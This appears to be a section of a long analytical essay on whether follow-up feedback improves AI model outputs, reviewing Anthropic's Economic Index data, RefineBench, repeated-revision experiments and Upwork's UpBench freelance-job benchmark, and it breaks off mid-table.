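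Researchers evaluating older dialogue systems dealt with this by measuring rounds and success together. *PARADISE*, a 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, combines task success with penalties, commonly including one for the number of turns. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), only task success and the number of repetitions were significant when researchers fitted the framework to users' satisfaction. This suggests that having to repeat themselves matters more to users than the length of the conversation.

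An outcome measure is most needed in comparisons between models. If users of one model give up after two rounds and users of another finish the job in four, the first model has the lower round count.

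## Claude in conversation and in single calls

In the student pilot, users reported whether a conversation had worked. Nobody can collect such reports for a million conversations, so Anthropic had its model Claude read transcripts and judge the outcomes. Anthropic (2026) published the results in January in *Economic primitives*, a report in its Economic Index series on how people use Claude. The results appear to show Claude handling far longer tasks in a conversation than in a single call.

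The data are a million conversations from Claude.ai, the public chat site, and a million records from the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both samples come from one week in November 2025, when most conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Claude.ai conversation can run for many rounds, but each API record is a single request and its reply because the data don't link one request to the next.

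Some API records come from the middle of a longer session, so they aren't first responses. A coding program may call Claude once to find a bug, again to fix it and again to test the fix, and each call would be a separate record. The API success rate is therefore only a rough stand-in for a first-response score.

### Claude as judge and timekeeper

Anthropic asked Claude whether each task had succeeded and compared its answers with a human researcher's. The comparison used a small set of Claude.ai transcripts whose users had sent feedback, and internal and synthetic examples for the API. Claude's answers agreed with the human ratings better when it was asked a simple question about success than a detailed one. Anthropic describes its measures as directionally accurate, so they are more useful for comparing tasks than for stating exact success rates.

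Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person working alone. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method. The prompt asks how many hours a competent professional with the necessary skills, background and tools would need for the work Claude did. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a good result because Claude saw only a title and a description, while the developers knew the code. But Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

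### The two lines

Anthropic sorted the transcripts by task using O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation. All requests for "modifying software to correct errors" count as one task, however different the bugs. Anthropic then compared each task's success rate with its estimated time.

In the API data, success falls from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. A straight line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The Claude.ai line falls much more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

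| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 67% | 49% |
| Estimated time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Line reaches 50% success | about 19 hours (extrapolated) | 3.5 hours |

The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation and is sensitive to the slope of the line. If the Claude.ai line passes near the overall average of 67% at 3.1 hours, success falls by about 1.1 percentage points per hour. With a loss of 1.5 points per hour, it would reach 50% at about 14 hours, and with a loss of 0.75 points, at about 26 hours. Success also may not keep falling in a straight line.

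The 3.5-hour figure is also less reliable than it looks. API calls succeed 49% of the time on average, and the average call represents 1.7 hours of human work. A straight line fitted to the individual records would pass through that average point, so if it sloped down at all, it would cross 50% before 1.7 hours. Anthropic's line probably crosses later because it gives rare tasks as much weight as common ones, and the common ones fail more often.

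### Could corrections explain the gap?

Anthropic suggests the reason is that a conversation lets people break a long task into steps and correct course after each one. It tentatively offers the same reason for the difference in average success.

This could work, because the repair rates it would require don't seem far-fetched. Suppose Claude would complete 49% of the Claude.ai tasks in the first round. By the repair formula, a single refinement request would have to fix 35% of the failures to bring the total to 67%. With three requests, each would have to fix only about 13.5% of the remaining failures.

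The gentler slope is harder to explain. If refinement fixed 35% of failures regardless of task length, success would rise from 60% to 74% on short tasks and from 45% to 64% on long ones. The gap would shrink from 15 points to ten, but success on Claude.ai seems to drop only about five points over the same range. Refinement would therefore have to fix a larger share of failures on long tasks. Perhaps it does, since someone with a day's work at stake has more reason to keep going.

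But part of the gentler slope could come from the way Anthropic measured length. The time estimate covers all the work Claude did in a transcript. If someone asks for ten product descriptions in one Claude.ai conversation, each of which would take a copywriter half an hour, the conversation counts as one five-hour task. A company that requests the same ten through the API produces ten half-hour records. The work is equally easy in both cases, so enough conversations like this would flatten the line even if users never corrected anything. Anthropic did record whether a conversation contained several tasks, so it could check how often this happens.

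Claude also had more evidence when it judged conversations. A user's reply that the code now runs largely settles whether the task succeeded, but a single API record ends before anyone can react. A call from the middle of a job may look unfinished.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, shows how much the standard of proof matters. When users had at least intermediate expertise, Claude judged 91–92% of sessions at least partly successful. Only 28–33% met the strictest standard, which required full success and hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. By that standard, a chart like the one in the January report might show no 50% crossing.

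The same study has some evidence for the correction explanation. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 60% of those with novices still ended in at least partial success, compared with about 80% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors. People who know the subject seem better at getting Claude back on track. However, Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Users whose corrections happened to work may have been rated more expert for that reason.

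### Could it be the choice of tasks?

Anthropic's alternative explanation is selection, since Claude's users choose which tasks to bring. If they avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate will be higher than Claude would manage on tasks picked at random. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead gives every model the same set of software tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 reached 50% success on tasks about two hours long. Selection also differs between the two channels, because companies use the API for work they can automate, while people go to Claude.ai with work that benefits from some back-and-forth.

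The most obvious difference between API and Claude.ai tasks is the share that involves software. Computer and mathematical tasks make up 52% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use, and software is harder than most things people bring. On Claude.ai, software development requests succeed 61% of the time, compared with 78% for help with everyday life. If every API call were a software request with a 61% chance of success, the API average would still be 12 points higher than it is. The extra software can therefore explain at most about a third of the 18-point gap in success rates, and only a point or two given the actual shares.

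Selection within one kind of task is much harder to rule out. A company might send Claude ten thousand scanned invoices, including the illegible ones, whereas a person would upload only the three they could read. But Claude.ai users more often bring tasks they couldn't do alone, and their tasks are longer. Both differences should lower the success rate on Claude.ai. I don't see how to estimate the net effect from the published averages.

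### What a fair test would need

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same tasks to the same model and randomly assign users to one round or, say, five. Users would need to know their number of rounds before they start, because someone who can follow up later may put less into the opening request. Graders who don't know which reply they are reading should score both the first and the last. Researchers should estimate how long each task would take a human from the task itself, before any work begins, so that a long conversation can't inflate the estimate.

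A third group could ask Claude to try again without saying what was wrong. If they did as well as the users who gave corrections, the benefit would come from extra attempts, not feedback. Controlled evidence from freelance jobs shows that feedback rescues some failed work, but it doesn't show how much of this gap is due to feedback.

Anthropic could run an easier check by scoring conversations it already has, once after the first reply and again at the end. Both scores would cover the same user and task. The first score would be unfairly low for people who deliberately began with a rough request, but it would still show how much of the 67% was there after one round.

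In a companion post, *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, Anthropic (2026) promised to keep tracking the measure, but the main texts of the next two Economic Index reports, from March and June 2026, don't update either line. In mid-November, Anthropic's index page still listed its last update as June 26. The 3.5-hour and 19-hour figures therefore describe late-2025 models, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

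### Which requests people refine

The Economic Index sorts conversations into five modes. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user also delegates a task but comments on the result as needed. In task iteration, the user and Claude work on something together over several rounds. The other two modes are learning and validation (asking for feedback on one's own work).

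In November 2025, directive use made up 64% of API records and 32% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 39% of Claude.ai conversations in August. Anthropic found that the shift away from directive use on Claude.ai extended across occupations and that most of the growth in collaborative use was task iteration. New features such as file creation and memory may have contributed to the shift.

The words "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" stand out in descriptions of the tasks with the most task iteration, while "create", "develop" and "draft" are typical of directive use. An earlier Anthropic analysis, from March 2025, found the most task iteration in the work of copywriters and editors, unlike that of translators and interpreters.

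This is suggestive for creative work, but the words come from summaries of tasks, not from users' messages. "Edit" may mean that someone pasted in their own short story, in which case the first edit isn't a refinement request. If someone has Claude draft a story and later reworks it in a new conversation, the first conversation would probably count as directive and the second as task iteration.

The labels also put refinement requests in two different categories. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The second request is a refinement, but Anthropic classifies the exchange as a feedback loop, which it groups with directive use under "automation". A high automation share therefore doesn't mean that people accepted the first reply.

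Refinement looks far more common in the AI Fluency Index, at 85.7% of conversations, but Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, after screening out greetings, test messages and small talk. If half of all conversations ended after one round (a hypothetical figure), the share with refinement would be at most about 43%. The index also counts refinement wherever it occurs in a conversation, while the Economic Index assigns each conversation a single mode.

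In the 12.3% of conversations that produced something like a document or an app, refinement was 9.7 percentage points more common than in the rest, but users were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have checked the work elsewhere, for example by running the code. Either way, a model used to judge success from the transcript can easily miss a fault that nobody mentions.

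The number of rounds also varies with the product. In the June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt, although Anthropic describes the requests as similar. Some Claude Code users may have saved detailed instructions in a file or edited the post by hand afterwards. Still, the 13-round median evidently reflects how people work in a chat window as much as what a blog post needs.

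### Do experienced users succeed because they refine more?

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group's conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often. The difference was about three points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about four after also controlling for the model, the country and whether the use was for work.

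Experienced users also refined more. Task iteration made up 28.2% of their conversations, compared with 24.5% for newer users, according to Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might*, which reports figures from the study. Directive use made up 29.4% of experienced users' conversations and 38.1% of newer users'.

Most of the experienced users' four-point advantage in success must come from something other than more frequent refinement, such as clearer opening requests or more useful corrections. The groups differ by only 3.7 points in task iteration, so switching a conversation to task iteration would have to raise its chance of success by more than 100 points to produce that advantage. Even if the whole 8.7-point difference in directive use counted, each switch would have to add about 46 points.

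The difference may also arise because, as Anthropic points out, early users may be more technical and people who got poor results may have left before reaching six months. Following the same people from their first week would show whether they improve.

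## Repeated revision with vague and with specific feedback

Records of ordinary use can't isolate the effect of a follow-up message, because users decide what to ask after seeing the reply. A controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researchers choose the message. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise the same piece of work eleven times, with the same instruction each time, and scored all twelve versions.

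### Twelve versions of one answer

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each worked on 50 tasks in each of three domains:

- Ideation: propose a scientific idea in 100 to 200 words from a keyword such as "ocean currents".
- Code: solve a data-science problem in Python.
- Mathematics: solve an olympiad problem with a difficulty rating above seven out of ten.

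Each domain had five instructions. Three were vague and nearly synonymous: "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it". The other two were specific. The model had to make ideas more novel or more practical, make code faster or more readable, and, in mathematics, elaborate on each step or try an alternative method. If every combination ran once, there were 3,000 conversations and 36,000 replies.

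From the second round on, the model received only its own last output and the instruction, without the original task. Javaji and colleagues did this to test whether a model can keep improving its work without reminders. In an ordinary chat, the first request stays in the conversation. The vague instructions, as worded in the appendix, also included praise for the previous output as good, whether or not it was correct.

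The code had to pass the benchmark's tests. In mathematics, a Gemini model compared each final answer with the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity, and the code for readability and pragmatism (whether its complexity suited the problem).

Four further measures describe how much the text changed, but not how good it is. To compare meanings, Javaji and colleagues turned each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. *Drift from origin* is one minus the cosine similarity between the first reply and the current one, and *volatility* is the same calculation for two consecutive replies. *Lexical novelty* is the share of a reply's two- and three-word phrases that are new to the conversation. The *growth factor* is the reply's length divided by that of the first reply.

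### More novel and less feasible ideas

The ideation tasks are the experiment's creative case. In one conversation, Claude started from "ocean currents" and had to make its idea more novel and surprising in every round:

| Round | Idea | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swarms of tiny sensors that follow currents and map them | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | Engineered plankton with built-in sensors and glowing alerts | 8 | 2 |
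| 3 | Quantum-entangled organisms that form an ocean-sized mind | 9 | 1 |
| 12 | The ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography | 9 | 1 |

Originality rose by three points to 9 and feasibility fell by four to 1, and both scores stayed there from the third round to the last. The average of the two was therefore highest in the first round. Whether the early revisions improved the idea depends on what it is for. A scientist looking for a project would have done better to stop at the sensors, but a novelist might have preferred the ocean-sized mind.

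The missing task probably made this worse, because the opening request asked for an idea that was feasible as well as original, and Claude could no longer see that request after the first round. A user could also have objected to the plankton. When Claude was told to make the idea more practical, its ideas had nearly perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by round eight. Javaji and colleagues recommend asking for novelty first and tightening the idea afterwards. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test it, because no conversation switched instructions.

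The models differed greatly in how long they kept producing new text. Under the novelty instruction, 84% of Claude's phrases were still new in round 12, compared with 81% for GPT-OSS, 62% for GPT-3.5 and 8% for Llama. Llama was mostly repeating itself by then, and its last reply was more than 16 times as long as its first. This measure, which Javaji and colleagues call "creative stamina", is a poor guide to the quality of the ideas, since an absurd new claim about the ocean counts as much as a new mechanism.

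They also report that replies change only incrementally from about the fifth round. That fits Llama, whose volatility under the novelty instruction fell from 0.155 in round two to 0.028 in round 12. Claude's fell only from 0.242 to 0.207, so its ideas were still changing almost as much in round 12 as in round two.

This is limited evidence about creative work in general, because the ideas were scientific proposals, not stories or poems, and no person judged them. Gemini also received all twelve versions together, so the earlier ones may have affected its ratings of the later ones, even though it was told to judge each independently.

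### Code that gets worse

Pass rates for code show little gain from revision, although Javaji and colleagues summarise their findings as early gains in ideas and code. The two stronger models, Claude and GPT-OSS, did best in round one, before any request for improvement. Claude passed the tests on 90% of tasks in one set of runs. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by round four. Someone who sent three requests for improvement and kept only the latest version would usually have ended up with broken code, so the first-response score would greatly overestimate their result.

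The programs also grew much longer. After eleven requests to "make it better", Claude's code had on average about 44 times as many lines as its first version.

Some of the collapse may come from hiding the task, since the models weren't told which function name or output format they had to preserve to pass the tests. In one of Llama's conversations, the code passed in ten of the twelve rounds and failed in the other two because of an undefined name and an unclosed quotation mark. Neither error involved the method. The instructions also gave the models no way to indicate that the code was finished.

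Asking a model to improve a specific quality helped with that quality at least some of the time. GPT-OSS's readability rating rose from 8.64 to 9.10 when it was told to make its code more readable, although readable code can still be wrong. But Claude's pragmatism rating fell from 9.34 to 2.44 when it was told to make its code faster.

### Late gains in mathematics

In mathematics, more rounds did help. Averaged over the five instructions, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Most of the newly correct solutions appeared between rounds eight and twelve.

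The instruction to elaborate on each step worked best by far. With that instruction, Claude finished at 76%, Llama at 82% and GPT-OSS at 74%. If the instructions count equally in the averages, Claude's final accuracy averaged about 37.5% with the other four, only five points above where it started. Asking for an alternative method was also specific, but accuracy with it often stayed below 20%.

Small differences in wording also affected the results more than a user would expect. Llama finished at about 44% with "make it better", 34% with "improve it" and no more than 16% with "refine it".

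Javaji and colleagues suggest that elaborating forces a model to expand its reasoning until it finds a correct path. They may be right, but there are reasons to doubt Llama's 82%. This small model got 93% of the problems wrong at first, yet it ended up ahead of Claude without seeing the problem again after round one. The experiment had no comparison group that solved each problem afresh twelve times. The grading could also partly explain the result, since a language model judged the long solutions and there was no exact check of the answer.

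Vague feedback can also undo a correct answer. In one problem, which amounted to linking any two numbers whose sum is a square, the task was to find the smallest n for which the links connect all the numbers from 1 to n. The answer is 14. With only 13 numbers, the group 2, 7 and 9 is cut off from the rest, and 14 connects it because 2 + 14 = 16 and 11 + 14 = 25. Claude, which was told to improve its solution each time, first answered 15. It gave the correct answer from round three to round six, then went back to 15 in round seven and kept that answer until the end.

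Nothing in the instruction could have prevented this. Claude received the same message after a correct answer as after a wrong one.

### Feedback that depends on the answer

Instructions that give a direction, such as "Make it faster", are specific, but they don't identify a fault either. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested feedback that identifies faults. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 domains. About a third are mathematics, and the rest include statistics problems, California bar exam questions and essay questions from South Korean universities.

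Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 9.9 on average. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers revised it. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 checklist items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 marks every reply against the checklist, and a reply passes only if it meets every item.

In one bar exam question, Steve agrees to sell Belle a lakeside plot with five hundred-year-old oaks for $400,000. The contract gives the wrong name for the access road. Steve then gets an offer of $550,000 from someone else, decides to break the contract and plans to cut down the oaks. The question asks what remedies Belle can seek.

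This question's checklist has 15 items. One is whether the reply discusses reformation, a court's power to correct the mistaken road name. Another is whether it explains that Belle could get a lower price if Steve fells the trees first. Suppose a model's first answer leaves out both points but meets the other 13 items. It has met 87% of the checklist and still fails. What happens next depends on the condition:

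- In self-refinement, the next message tells the model to continue refining if there is room for improvement and otherwise to stop. It mentions neither point.
- In *guided refinement*, the model learns which parts of its answer fail. The program turns each unmet checklist question into a statement, so the message states that the response should discuss reformation and the price reduction.
- In partly guided refinement, Lee and colleagues make only half of the checklist available for feedback, here seven items. If reformation is among the seven and the price reduction isn't, the model has to notice the second omission itself.

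Lee and colleagues tested 34 models over five rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems passed by eight of them:

| Model | Round 1 | Self-refinement, round 5 | Guided, round 2 | Guided, round 3 | Guided, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 98.4 |
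| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 70.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 77.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 30.1 |

Self-refinement made almost no difference. Across all 34 models, the change over four revisions ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores didn't collapse as they did for code in the 12-round experiment, perhaps partly because these models could stop revising, which they did after three or four rounds on average.

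A stable pass rate can hide losses on individual checklist items, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. Between its second and third rounds, the model stopped meeting about 43% of the items it had met and began meeting about 14% of those it had missed. It also wrote about 70% fewer reasoning tokens (the units of text a model generates while thinking before it answers) after the first round, and often concluded that its solution was already complete.

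With guidance, most large models passed over 90% of problems or came close, but the same kind of feedback helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.1 repaired a net 77% of its failures in the first guided revision, then 69%, 51% and 43% of the remaining failures in the next three rounds. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 15% in the first round and 5–7% in each later round.

### The effect on rankings

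The first-response scores are a poor guide to how these models rank for someone who gives this kind of feedback. GPT-5 ranked second of 34 in round one but 15th after four rounds of guidance. DeepSeek-R1 started 19 points behind GPT-5 and finished 12 points ahead.

GPT-5's result may be partly due to the 10,000-token limit on replies. In round one it passed more problems than GPT-4.1 but met a smaller share of all checklist items (53.4% versus 67.9%), which could happen if some replies hit the limit and came out incomplete or empty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might change their results.

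Part of the improvement from guided refinement may come from matching how the grader applies the checklist, because a model gets four more chances to satisfy the grader, including on items that the grader wrongly marked as unmet. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with human judges on about 90% of sampled items. If it made independent errors on 10% of items, it would pass a perfect reply to a ten-item problem only 35% of the time. The near-perfect final scores show that its errors don't follow this pattern.

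### Does the feedback give away the answer?

Telling a model which checklist items it failed can reveal part or all of the answer. One biology question lists eight groupings, each matching a type of mimicry or warning signal with two species, and asks which three are correct. A checklist item requires the reply to select only the correct groupings, "1, 4, and 8". A model that fails this item would receive those numbers in the next message. Passing in round two would then not show that the model can correct its biology, since it could copy the answer.

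Most of the paper's sample checklists reveal less of the answer. The bar exam item names reformation but leaves the model to explain the doctrine and apply it to the road. In their prompt for drafting checklists, Lee and colleagues also warn against only checking whether something from the reference answer appears in the reply. But they don't report how many items contain an answer, so readers can't remove those items from the scores.

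The results from the other conditions partly answer the objection. In partly guided refinement, models corrected what the feedback mentioned and still struggled with the rest, so the improvement comes from the information in the feedback and not simply from another attempt. This also partly supports the objection, because the models didn't learn to find the remaining faults themselves. But the small models' results weaken it further. Llama 3.1 8B still failed 70% of problems after four rounds of explicit guidance, so being told what is missing isn't enough.

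In a further test, two models received the whole checklist without being told which items their answers had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one revision and reached 75.8% by round five. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%. For both models, the unmarked checklist closed about two-thirds, or slightly more, of the gap between self-refinement and guided refinement.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their answers but don't know what needs fixing. However, once a model had the criteria, it could find many of its own failures, so the original request may not have told it what a complete answer needed. If so, low self-refinement scores partly reflect underspecified requests. The biology item is a reason for caution here too, because a model shown the whole checklist also sees any answers in it.

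How much the leak matters depends on what the user knows. Someone who wants a four-minute wedding speech already knows the length they want, so stating it leaks nothing. But someone who asks which groupings are correct presumably can't reply that the answer should have been 1, 4 and 8. Guided scores are therefore more informative about work in which users know what they want than about problems they can't solve themselves.

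Users usually give some guidance. In one of the WildChat analyses described earlier, requests to try again that included feedback were more than five times as common as those that didn't. This feedback is probably less complete than a list of every failed criterion, so most real follow-ups fall between the two conditions.

### Feedback from someone who doesn't know the answer

One way to reduce the leak is to keep the answer from whoever gives the feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, had 13 open models act both as students, who solve problems, and as teachers, who comment on wrong attempts. By default, the teachers didn't see the answer. A student had up to ten attempts and stopped at the first correct one. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose between the first attempt and the tenth:

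| Task | No feedback | Student's own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Students who received no feedback gained roughly half as much as students with the best teacher. Measuring only the improvement with feedback would therefore overstate the effect of the comments, because some of the gain comes from trying again. The difference between feedback and no feedback might be smaller with a typical teacher, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.

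The gains without feedback look much better than the self-refinement scores in RefineBench, but the conditions were also easier. An attempt ended once the answer was correct, so a later revision couldn't replace it with a wrong one. Most of these tasks also require a single correct answer rather than meeting ten criteria at once.

Differences between students explained 77–97% of the variation in gains, while differences between teachers explained only 1–12%. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than Gemma 4 31B on the first response in three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished ahead.

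Cupiał and colleagues also tested teachers who knew the answer. On the language puzzles, success within ten rounds rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, but on the grid puzzles it rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%. In an audit of two of the tasks, no more than 5% of teachers' comments leaked the solution. An informed teacher can evidently help a lot while rarely stating the answer, although strong hints may not have counted as leaks.

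### Do newer models still need to be told?

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, tested 16 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. On tasks that require specialist knowledge, they took the criteria that a first answer failed and measured how many the best later attempt met. The figures combine five models with 30 tasks each:

| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
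|---|---|
| Only the original task, with a fresh start | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Revising after a detailed critique worked no better than starting over unless the critique's writer knew the grading criteria. For these tasks, the difficulty is again knowing what those criteria are. Yen and colleagues note that feedback directly showing the failed criteria or tests reveals part of what they grade, so those scores measure how well a model does when given that information.

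Even then, models often didn't do what the feedback asked. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 842 revisions across four benchmarks and judged that 44% dealt with all the feedback, 34% with some and 22% with none. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women and has to refuse a request from a user on a men's netball team, stating the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every time but kept giving the netball team as the reason, so it failed all five attempts. Some revisions that dealt with every comment also failed because they broke something that had been right.

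On code, by contrast, vague feedback helped Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it was told only that its program had failed, its success rate within five attempts was 17 to 26 points higher than with five independent tries. It could apparently work out the fault from the code. The same message helped Qwen3 Coder Flash little, and 48% of its revisions were exact copies of the previous attempt. The usefulness of such feedback can thus depend on whether the model is able to check its own work.

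An agent can also improve without any verdict on its answer if it has another source of information. *AREX-2* (2026) describes a research agent that decides for itself whether to accept, refine or restart an answer. Its accuracy on difficult research questions rose from 64.8% to 84.0% as its budget grew from 47 to 143 model calls per question. But the agent gathers new evidence while it works, unlike a model rereading its own essay. Developers seem to have concluded that outside information helps. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost all the new systems it covers base their critiques on an outside signal, such as retrieved documents or the result of running the code.

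These experiments suit creative work least well because they all need a test, a correct answer or a list of criteria. Someone revising a poem may not know what is wrong until they see a version that fixes it, and may change their mind about what they want. Comments from human experts on paid freelance work come closer to that situation, but no one has compared the vague and guided conditions on a poem judged by its author.

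## Freelance jobs before and after one round of expert feedback

Upwork runs an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, so it has a large supply of real, paid jobs. In *UpBench* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues, all at Upwork, had three AI agents attempt 322 of these jobs. Freelancers graded and commented on the results, and the agents then revised their work on most of the jobs they had failed.

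Upwork has a commercial interest in finding that agents do poorly alone and better with a freelancer's help. Its page about the benchmark, which it also calls the Human+Agent Productivity Index, describes a future of work that "keeps humans at the center", and its announcement presents the results as support for its core thesis about people working with agents. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark is also meant to set quality standards for agents before they compete or collaborate with freelancers on the platform. The paper is much more careful than the marketing, and most of the objections below come from its own list of limitations.

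### The jobs and the rubrics

Yi and colleagues used only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone, meaning one delivery and one payment. Freelancers checked that each job could be done from the post and its attachments, without substantial follow-up questions. About 90% of the jobs paid between $10 and $200. According to Upwork, simple jobs like these make up less than 6% of the value of the work on its platform. This selection gives the agents a fair chance, but it leaves out jobs that would require a freelancer to keep going back to the client. The results therefore provide little evidence about underspecified requests, where extra rounds may matter most.

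For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria and labelled each critical, important, optional or a pitfall. A job counted as complete only if the deliverable met every critical and important criterion, so one missing column in a spreadsheet could fail otherwise good work.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All three used the same simple program, which planned the work, produced a deliverable and reflected on it. They could read attachments and save files but had no web access. When a job failed, the agent received its earlier deliverable with the grader's comments on each criterion and tried again. It did not revise jobs that had passed, so the completion rate could not fall.

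### Completion before and after

The job counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Model | First attempt | After one round of comments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% (128 jobs) | 51.2% (165) | 11.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% (64) | 32.3% (104) | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% (63) | 33.5% (108) | 14.0 points |

The first-response score clearly underestimated what a client could get by commenting once, but it was still a good guide to the ranking. Claude led by about 20 points before the comments and by about 18 after them. Gemini and GPT-5 swapped places, but Gemini had led by one job and GPT-5 ended up ahead by four. Differences that small could easily come from chance or from a strict grader, so they aren't evidence that feedback changes which model is better.

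Upwork advertises an increase in completion of "up to 70%". That figure is GPT-5's relative gain, 45 extra jobs on top of 63. The same calculation gives 29% for Claude, mainly because Claude completed twice as many jobs before feedback.

The gains are much smaller than those from guided refinement on checklist problems, where one revision took several models from under 30% to over 70%. Missing tools probably explain part of the difference. One sample job asks for a spreadsheet of every bank listed on a certain website, and expert feedback can't help an agent that can't open the site. Another asks for marketing contacts at American app companies, with working LinkedIn addresses. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the agent failed that job both alone and with an expert's guidance.

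The agents may also have known the criteria from the start. In the paper's pseudocode, they receive the rubric on the first attempt, but the description of their inputs mentions only the job post, the attachments and any earlier submissions. If they did have the rubric, they already knew what the grader wanted and learned from the comments only where they had failed, so one would expect a smaller gain.

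Counting only completed jobs also misses partial progress. Across all jobs, the average share of criteria met rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Among the failed jobs that the agents retried, the share rose by 40–70% relative to the first attempt. These figures suggest that the failed first attempts met less than half of their criteria on average, so many needed far more than a small correction.

### What the rescue rate counts

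Yi and colleagues also report a *rescue rate*, the share of failed jobs that passed after comments. They describe it in the text as a share of all the jobs that failed at first, but their formula divides only by the failures that got a second attempt. Some never did:

| Model | Failed at first | Retried | Rescued | Rescue rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 194 | 159 | 37 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
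| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 258 | 222 | 40 | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | 259 | 237 | 45 | 19.0% | 17.4% |

The choice of denominator affects any prediction of completion from these rates. In the repair formula introduced earlier, a first-response score of 39.8% and a repair rate of 19.1% give 51.2% within two rounds, which is Claude's measured result. A repair rate of 23.3% gives 53.8%, which would be right only if the 35 jobs that Claude didn't retry were as fixable as the rest. Yi and colleagues don't explain why these jobs were left out. If graders skipped the hopeless ones, the 23.3% rescue rate overstates how much comments can help with a typical failure.

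Claude has the highest rescue rate but the smallest gain in points because it had fewer failures to rescue. A company could quote the rescue rate to show that its model uses feedback well, and a company with a weak model could quote the relative gain.

Only Claude got a third attempt. If it had again repaired 19.1% of its remaining failures, it would have completed about 60% of the jobs. Yi and colleagues fitted a curve with a ceiling to Claude's three results and estimated the ceiling at 57%, so the third attempt evidently added less than a constant repair rate would predict. They used the same ceiling to forecast third-attempt results for Gemini and GPT-5, but those forecasts are rough because the team expects stronger agents to have higher ceilings.

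### Creative and technical jobs

The completion rates by category, before and after comments, are the closest thing here to a comparison of creative and technical work. The count of 19 software jobs is inferred from the percentages and the total.

| Category | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
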